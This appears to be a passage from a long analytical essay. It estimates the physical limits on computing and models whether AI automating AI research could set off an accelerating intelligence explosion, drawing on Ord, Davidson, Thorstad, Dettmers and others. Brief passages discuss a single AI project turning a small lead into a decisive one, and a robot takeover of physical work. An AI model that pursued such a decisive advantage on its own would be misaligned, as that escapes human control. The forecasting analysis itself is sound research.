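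Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list typical figures for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. An operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 trillionths, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as performing one operation with it.

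Memory also limits speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* gives the specifications of Nvidia's GB300, a rack of 72 AI chips. The rack can perform 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on four-bit numbers, while its memory can deliver 576 trillion bytes a second. To use its full arithmetic capacity, the rack must perform more than 900 operations on every number it fetches. But a language model writing a reply performs only two operations per parameter for each word fragment, a multiplication and an addition. A rack that served a single user would therefore leave more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity idle. Companies avoid this by producing hundreds of replies at once, so that each parameter they fetch serves all of them.

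Distance also limits computation, because no signal travels faster than light. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Light takes a millionth of a second, or about 1,800 cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres long. It takes 67 thousandths of a second, or more than 100 million cycles, to reach the other side of the Earth. That is still less than a person's reaction time, so delay doesn't rule out a planet-sized computer. But distant parts would have to work for millions of cycles between exchanges of data, and many computations don't divide up that way.

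Ho and colleagues combined several of these constraints to estimate how efficient CMOS chips could become. They started with the transistors:

FLOP per joule = 1 / (Q × N),

where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of switches in one operation. For Q they took 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which allows for the barrier that reliability requires. For N they began with a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time, giving a minimum of 30. Real chips also need control circuits, so the upper end of their range is 3,000. Together these give anything from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule.

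Adding the energy lost in charging wires and through leakage gives an estimated limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of current chips. Wires account for a larger share of the energy used as transistors have shrunk, because the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed, and better insulation could reduce it at most about fourfold. The estimate is highly uncertain. At the bottom of the range for transistors alone, efficiency could improve only about 14-fold.

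The energy efficiency of AI chips has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. The estimated limit for CMOS is a 200-fold gain, which is between seven and eight doublings and would take about 20 years at that pace.

### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain is the only known example of human-level general intelligence, and it runs on 20 watts. How it compares with a chip depends on how much computation it does, which nobody has measured directly. The most thorough estimate is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³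 to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also used Landauer's limit. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot exceed 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. After comparing several methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

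At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 100 watts, five times as much as the brain. The table shows how this power use changes across Carlsmith's range of estimates and with more efficient chips. The last column uses 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, the maximum if each operation erases ten bits at Landauer's limit.

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Present chips | CMOS limit | Landauer-based ceiling |
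|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 watt | 0.002 watts | 0.3 millionths of a watt |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 watts | 0.2 watts | 33 millionths of a watt |
| 10¹⁷ | 10,000 watts | 21 watts | 0.003 watts |
| 10²¹ | 100 million watts | 210,000 watts | 33 watts |

On the middle estimate of 10¹⁵, matching all eight billion human brains would take 0.8 trillion watts with current chips, about 4 per cent of the energy humanity uses. At the Landauer-based ceiling, it would take less than 300 kilowatts, a small fraction of what one large data centre uses.

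These figures overstate what the chips can do in practice, because they assume that every chip runs at full speed and never waits for data. Memory may be the harder requirement to meet. If each synapse needed one byte of storage, a single brain would need 100 to 1,000 trillion bytes. A GB300 rack holds 20.7 trillion bytes in its fast memory, so one brain would fill about 5 to 50 racks, each drawing over 100 kilowatts. However, nobody knows whether an equally capable AI system would need to store a number for every synapse, and many copies of the same system could share one set of numbers.

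A very high compute requirement for AGI would undermine forecasts that depend on large numbers of AI workers. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives the example of robots controlled by a data centre. If each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips, a rapid robot takeover of physical work would be implausible. If the computation for each robot used only 100 watts, its power consumption would hardly matter.

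### An estimate of the total headroom

Effective compute can grow through better software, better chips and more chips. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) added up the remaining room for growth in all three. They describe the paper as a rough research note.

Their software figure starts with the computation a person does while learning. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. They assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, human learning would be 100,000 times as efficient as GPT-6's training, which leaves at least five orders of magnitude to gain.

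They do not regard the brain as the limit either. People spend only a small part of their time in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and the brain gets too little data for its size. Evolution also searched blindly and was limited to designs that cells could build. Davidson estimated the room for improvement beyond the brain at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

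For chips, they used the 200-fold estimate for CMOS, or about two orders of magnitude. To find the limit for any irreversible chip, they assumed that each operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and puts out one. The operation therefore loses eight bits, and they raised this to ten to cover the intermediate steps. This gives the ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above present chips.

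Finally, they estimated how far the energy supply would allow chip production to grow. By their figures, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply it by a further factor of roughly a billion.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
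|---|---|
| Software | 13 (range 9 to 17) |
| Chip technology, current paradigm | 2 |
| Chip technology, up to the Landauer-based ceiling | 6 (including the 2 above) |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | 9 more |

Effective compute could grow by about 24 orders of magnitude with energy from the Earth, and by about 33 with all the energy of the Sun. As a rule of thumb, each jump from one GPT generation to the next takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so 24 orders of magnitude would be eight such jumps.

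The software figure is the largest and the least certain. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no training run has come close to 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest that Epoch AI has published an estimate for used about 5 × 10²⁶. Using that number reduces the gap to human learning from five orders of magnitude to 2.7, or 500-fold. This lowers the range for software to roughly 7 to 15, with a midpoint just under 11, and the two totals to about 22 and 31.

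Even this correction assumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has learned as much as a person. If today's models fall short of people, a comparable one would need more computation, and the gap would be wider. The gap also depends on Carlsmith's uncertain estimate of the brain's computation. It is 4.7 orders of magnitude if the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s, but only 0.7 if it does 10¹⁷.

Most of the software total, though, comes from the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude by which software might surpass the brain, and Davidson and colleagues give reasons for this range but no calculation. Someone who studied all the time instead of a tenth of it would gain one order of magnitude, so even four would require several improvements of that size. Twelve is hard to believe, because software would have to learn what a person learns in 30 years using only 10¹² FLOP, which one current AI chip can perform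 in about a thousandth of a second. A person hears and reads several hundred million words in 30 years, so 10¹² FLOP allows only a few thousand operations per word. Far better teaching material might make most of those words unnecessary, but there is no evidence yet that it could do so on this scale.

The chip figure is also somewhat high, because it assumes that a chip can erase bits at exactly Landauer's limit, with no allowance for errors. With the most favourable values that Ho and colleagues consider, 30 switches at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules each, the ceiling drops to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, five orders of magnitude above present chips. A different technology might need fewer switches, but it would still have to cope with thermal noise.

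The energy figure is more modest than it sounds because AI used so little electricity to begin with. The world generates about 3.4 trillion watts on average, and AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of that, or 3 to 10 billion watts. Multiplying this by 300,000 gives 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is close to the 1 per cent threshold for a transformation of planetary resources.

Adding orders of magnitude also assumes that all the gains can happen at once. A method that saves arithmetic but needs more memory would be less useful on chips that already spend most of their energy moving data. Still, the case for a high ceiling doesn't depend on the doubtful parts. Two orders of magnitude from CMOS and seven from software, the bottom of the corrected range, would multiply effective compute a billionfold with no increase in power.

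### Whether hardware gains are nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that run AI models on low-precision numbers, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that even another tenfold improvement from chips is out of reach. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do everything people can. Dettmers starts from the premise that "computation is physical". A useful computation must combine numbers locally and bring in information from further away. Smaller transistors make the local part more efficient, but they help much less with moving data, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. This is why a processor's small inner memory, or cache, is faster than its larger outer caches, although all of them use the same technology. Manufacturers could easily build a chip that does vastly more arithmetic,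 he writes, but its memory could not supply data fast enough.

From this he concludes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers could add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and the move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. His own research suggests that going below four bits brings trade-offs instead of clear gains. He also considers the transformer close to physically optimal.

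He also claims that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI used to get these from GPUs that improved exponentially at little extra cost. Without such GPUs, developers have to pay for the growth directly. A superintelligent system would need the same growth in resources, so he thinks it could fill gaps in what is possible but not set off runaway growth.

The point about resources is hard to dispute and agrees with the GPT rule of thumb. The disagreement is over how many more thousandfold increases are possible. Dettmers's argument about data movement fits the figures on memory energy and wires, but Ho and colleagues included wires in their model and still found that a 200-fold gain was possible. Low precision cannot explain that gain, because their estimate already assumes four-bit numbers.

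Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs) at the company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that chips often do only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic they could during leading training runs, and often less than 10 per cent when models answer users. He argued that better software could recover much of the unused capacity. He also said that current models do not yet reflect the newest hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips and the largest clusters of new ones had yet to show results.

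Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would be a fivefold gain, but developers could make it only once, like the one-off features on Dettmers's list. Some capacity also goes unused because chips are waiting for data, which is Dettmers's own complaint. Fu's reply is therefore good evidence that progress need not stop soon, but it is little evidence about the ultimate limit. The two were closer on present uses when they debated in the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu said that AI agents could now help to write GPU kernels, which he regards as some of the hardest programming there is, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. If agents can write better kernels, AI is already helping to recover the capacity Fu described.

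Dettmers gave dates, which makes his argument easier to test than most. In December 2025 he expected one or perhaps two more years of scaling, meaning progress from larger models and training runs. He thought improvements to whole racks of chips would run out in 2026 or 2027. He had also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau.

AI capabilities had not plateaued by October 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the leading score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of the previous two years. The index does not show how much of the rise came from scale and how much from software. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that planned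 investment was 77 per cent above the previous year's. Dettmers's account would predict this combination of steady progress and steeply rising spending for as long as the money lasts.

The record on chips is mixed. The GB300 rack performs 50 per cent more four-bit operations than its predecessor, the GB200, but Epoch AI lists the same memory bandwidth for both, which is the imbalance Dettmers describes. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* that Vera Rubin, the next generation, began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia specifies about 22 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth for each Rubin chip, compared with 8 trillion for each chip in a GB300. Dettmers had counted better memory among the few improvements left, but a gain of more than two and a half times in one generation is hard to reconcile with his claim that GPUs would no longer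 improve meaningfully.

His forecasts for scaling and for racks run to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call them wrong. In an older forecast, a forum comment from about 2020, tim_dettmers wrote that chips would reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much after that. He thought two more orders of magnitude were realistic and anything more was wishful thinking, partly because chips in large clusters would spend too much time communicating. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest run with a published estimate has since used more than 1,000 times as much. Most of that increase came from larger clusters and bigger budgets.

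His pessimism in that comment also rested on a high estimate of the brain's computation, which he had put at around 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2015, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. At that rate, matching one brain would take 100 million watts with present chips and about 200,000 watts at the CMOS limit, and human-level AI on silicon would look hopeless. But today's language models run on hardware far below 10²¹ FLOP/s per copy, so the work they already do cannot require that much computation.

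## How fast self-improvement could accelerate

Even if AI has plenty of room to improve, how quickly it does so depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. If easier, progress speeds up until something stops it, but if harder, progress can become very slow well before it reaches the physical limits. Most research on premise 3, that AI doing AI research accelerates progress, describes both possibilities with one equation.

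### The growth equation

Let A be the capability of an AI system, measured on some scale. The system works on improving AI, so the speed at which A rises depends on A itself. The usual assumption is that the speed is proportional to a power of A:

dA/dt = k × A^r.

The constant k sets the initial pace, and r determines whether the pace increases. When A doubles, the speed of improvement rises 2^r-fold, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

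| r | Successive doublings (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Equal gains each year |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Slower and slower doublings |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite after 24 months |

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is called singular growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The equation must have stopped describing the world by the date when it reaches infinity.

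Human population growth once accelerated in a similar way. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. A larger population had more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people. The pattern broke down in the twentieth century, when richer families chose to have fewer children.

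### Adding AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that gives r a more concrete meaning:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much. The exponent β allows for ideas that get harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the percentage rate at which the same research team improves it falls by a factor of 2^β.

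With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model keeps slowing. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had too.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they run. The number of AI researchers is then C × A, where C is the available computation. Putting this in place of L gives

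dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

so that with fixed hardware r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which raises their output 2^λ-fold, while the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.9 instead, each takes 15 per cent more.

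### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate these exponents before AI takes over the work, because Jones's equation also applies to human researchers. When technology improves at a steady percentage rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty. This means that

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L.

This ratio is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles. Several papers also call it r, but it is a different number from the exponent in the growth equation, so it is called the returns ratio below. The returns ratio is above 1 exactly when that exponent is.

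*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. One system writes two papers, which double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two systems. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress would slow down. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings would take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the returns ratio is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

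For real software, Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Returns ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition study measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The last figure is much rougher. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year divided by the growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

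These studies leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as letting it use tools, and new methods that give it abilities no efficiency measure captures. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two, which gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. Both corrections are guesses about as large as the effect being estimated, and the final range includes values below and above 1.

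The result matters less to the first year than one might expect. Suppose AI has taken over the research and the first doubling takes a month. With a returns ratio of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, even as progress slows. With a ratio of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the total improvement would become infinite in less than three months.

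Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran many simulations that varied the distance to the limits of software and the returns ratio, which ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years' progress would. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them accepted that the distance to the limits was much more uncertain than the simulations had assumed. The estimates of that distance came largely from asking people to guess how far software could surpass the brain.

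Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less confident in the data. They counted published papers to measure research effort and got central estimates above 1 for image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models, but with very wide ranges. Counting only papers about language also leaves out some of the effort behind language models, which benefit from research in other fields. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", an idea inspired by work on images.

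The other approach used figures from OpenAI, where spending on computation had grown about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency rose about threefold. Weighting computation at two-thirds of the total effort gives a returns ratio of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The ratio would fall to about a third of that if the supply of chips stopped growing. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly, and including that effort would raise the ratio.

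Jones designed his equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that it still holds when the number rises by orders of magnitude. The equation puts no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

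### Acceleration without infinity

This waiting time is central to Ord's paper. He begins by showing that accelerating growth need not become infinite at all, even in a model with no waiting. If the speed of improvement is any function f(A), the time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

Growth is singular only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A log A, it is infinite, although A still outgrows every exponential. A system that started at 2 would reach 6.6, then 168, then 1.1 million, then 27 quadrillion, at equal intervals of time. Growth like this could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose, because they could build on one another's work. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, despite his association with the word "singularity", preferred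 this formula because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

Ord describes the range of formulas between exponential and singular growth as narrow, but it becomes much wider once the model includes development cycles. An AI system has to design a successor, and somebody has to train and test it, before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

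If every cycle takes the same time, growth can't become infinite by any given date, because only finitely many cycles can finish before then and each adds a finite amount. For example, a system whose level A starts at 1 and rises by A² in each cycle goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, but it never becomes infinite. The continuous version of the same formula becomes infinite at the moment when the first cycle would have ended.

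For singular growth, the cycles themselves have to shrink towards zero. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, which must both hold:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about motion.
- Capability must grow without any upper bound as the cycles continue.

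Greatly exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit (the first million cycles take about 14 years), so even huge gains per cycle do not produce a singularity. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many cycles fit into about 101 years, and a gain of only 1/n per cycle is enough. Whether a singularity occurs depends far more on how cycle time changes than on how much each cycle achieves.

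### Solomonoff's four years

The best-known example of shrinking cycles comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI systems running on those computers did the work of improving them, each doubling would also make the researchers twice as fast. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on:

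2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After four years the computers would be infinitely fast. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than one month, because somebody has to manufacture and install the new machines. The first five cycles take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. The table also shows the results with a six-month minimum.

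| Time since the start | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 times as fast | 4 | 4 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 | 64 |

With a one-month minimum, the singularity disappears, but speed still increases 4,096-fold in the fifth year, compared with fourfold under a six-month minimum. All three versions are identical for the first three years, so an observer could not tell during that time which one was occurring.

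Even the six-month version is optimistic. As Ord notes, Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor numbers, has needed ever more researchers and capital, and a new chip technology takes years to bring into production. Software cycles are a better candidate for acceleration. Eth and Davidson describe how developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train the next model faster. A 30-fold gain, for example, could let them train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. They suggest that training runs could eventually approach zero length if each was somewhat faster than the last. Under the theorem, a dwindling improvement like 1/n is not enough. A 10 per cent cut every time would be enough, but it would have to continue forever.

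Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any important cycle can shrink that far. Some cycles in AI research take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Developing better training methods takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, in seconds. But the model would stay the same, so he expects the gains from those cycles to run out soon.

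### Ceilings and phases

Capability may also reach a ceiling, and Ord lists several levels where this could happen. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. Any reasoner within the solar system has the energy of only one star, and expansion to others would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may be much worse than the best program. There may not be enough training data about skills that people cannot easily put into words. Finally, the AI that starts the process may have flaws that end the process early. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and neither would necessarily produce the all-knowing machine that some discussions assume.

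He combines the minimum cycle and the ceiling to describe how an explosion might unfold. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at today's pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles shorten and the growth rate climbs. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth is again exponential but much faster, provided each cycle still improves capability by the same percentage. If each cycle adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear instead. Eventually, capability nears the ceiling and growth slows.

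In this account, acceleration is a temporary phase between two periods of exponential growth. That is a weaker claim than a singularity, but it offers little reassurance about safety. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, the world would still make a decade of AI progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

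### What the models measure

Whether a forecast shows intelligence accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen at a roughly steady rate. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially, and nothing about chess makes one measure more correct than the other.

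The choice of scale matters less for identifying a singularity than for identifying acceleration, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. But the choice does matter when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. If a system makes one mistake every 100 tasks, then every 1,000, then every 10,000, and so on, the number of tasks between mistakes can go to infinity while reliability only rises from 99 per cent to 100. Ord warns that the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, is somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but a system could reach it and still be unable to learn from experience or come up with new ideas.

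In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter drew a related distinction between a speed explosion, in which minds run faster, and an intelligence explosion, in which they become able to solve problems that had been beyond them. He illustrated the first with a society of minds living inside a computer that keeps getting faster. Outsiders would see an explosion of activity, but the minds would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down, because each thought and discovery would take them as many steps as before. Under Hutter's mathematical definition, intelligence may have a maximum, so it could stop rising while speed continued to increase.

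Solomonoff's example is a speed explosion. The efficiency model with r = 1 + λ − β is in effect one too, except that the gain goes into more minds instead of faster ones. Faster or more numerous minds would help greatly with problems that people could solve with enough time. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would get through a year of thinking in 32 seconds. But it would experience a three-month training run as a wait of 250,000 years, so it would soon run out of useful things to do between experiments. For problems that need a better idea, more copies may not help at all. As Ho and Whitfill put it, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. Smarter AI researchers might avoid this problem, but there is hardly any evidence on how much research improves when researchers are smarter.

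### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad rejects the claim that acceleration would be sustained over several orders of magnitude of intelligence, a more specific claim than premise 3. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders mostly offer suggestive possibilities. This is a reasonable standard for singular growth through many orders of magnitude. Some acceleration over a few years is a much less extraordinary claim, and the estimates of the returns ratio are at least an attempt to test it.

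Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

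The models already account for this through β. An explosion requires software to improve faster than it gets harder to improve, and Thorstad's own figures for chips easily meet that condition. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. The returns ratio was therefore about five. An earlier estimate by Davidson for computing hardware in general was about seven. Drug research would do much worse, because spending has grown far faster than the number of approvals. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion in some fields and rules it out in others. Whether AI software meets the condition is still unknown, and its ratio must eventually fall to zero as software nears its limits.

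Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the models. A computer program that spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up can never run more than ten times faster. Thorstad expects the same of AI research, where a single step that is hard to speed up could delay the whole cycle. Ord's minimum generation time is a mathematical version of this objection. It rules out singular growth but still allows a large one-off speed-up, which would be tenfold in the example. Software efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year, so fitting ten years of that progress into one would improve it nearly 60,000-fold, if good ideas didn't run out first.

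The objection from physical constraints is weaker. Moore's law is nearing its end because transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and Thorstad takes this as a sign that machine intelligence will also run into physical limits. But present machines are far below the physical limits on computation, and better software can raise capability without smaller transistors.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power led to linear gains in performance at best. A good objection for chess and Go is that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a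 linear gain in rating means an exponential gain in the odds of winning. This objection does not apply to weather forecasts, where the scale measures something people actually want. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity hypothesis to produce a sensible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and they have not agreed on one. They need such a measure to claim that machines could become a thousand times more intelligent than people, though not to claim that efficiency could grow explosively.

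Thorstad criticizes two well-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which means r is at least 1. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed in 2014 that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, which gives r = 2. He reasoned that a roughly constant research effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, but the effort had grown enormously.

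Ord's mathematics supports the criticism of Chalmers. Whether growth becomes singular depends on the whole curve, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. For the same reason, a returns ratio below 1 today would not rule out a later explosion. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and so on, capability would never become infinite, even though the first few months would look like the start of a singularity.

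### One project or the whole economy

In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single project might build an AI good enough to improve itself, and that this AI could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, with many firms sharing in it.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees' and have a similar design, but people build cities and spacecraft. He argued that a modest change in one place, the brain, had made an enormous difference. Hanson attributed human success mainly to culture, which lets people accumulate ideas from millions of others. He thought that AI, too, would depend on very many small innovations made in many places, and that no single team could produce them faster than everybody else combined.

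Hanson also thought growth could become much faster. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of the same size would make it double every three weeks to three months. He expected this faster growth to come from an economy full of machine workers that traded with one another.

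The history of AI so far looks more like Hanson's description. Companies and universities borrow from each other, and so do different fields. This is the kind of sharing he had in mind, and it makes research effort hard for Ho and Whitfill to measure. A competitor can also train its own model on a leading model's outputs. But sharing takes time, and any delay matters more when progress is faster. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a company three months ahead of its rival has 1.8 times as much. If both companies progressed ten times as fast and the delay was still three months, the leader would have more than 300 times as much.

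Recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one, as Ord warns, even if companies became no better at keeping secrets. The outcome depends on how long each new generation takes compared with how long rivals need to copy an advance. If a generation takes a year and copying takes three months, rivals catch up before the next one appears. If a generation takes one month and copying still takes three, the leader stays three generations ahead.

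## Whether AI research can speed up without more hardware

How soon one generation of AI can follow another depends on what has to change between them. The table compares the three feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues distinguish and gives their rough probability that each loop, once fully automated by AI, could keep accelerating without the others.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
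|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and tools | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and manufacturing processes | Many months to make a new stock of chips | 65% |
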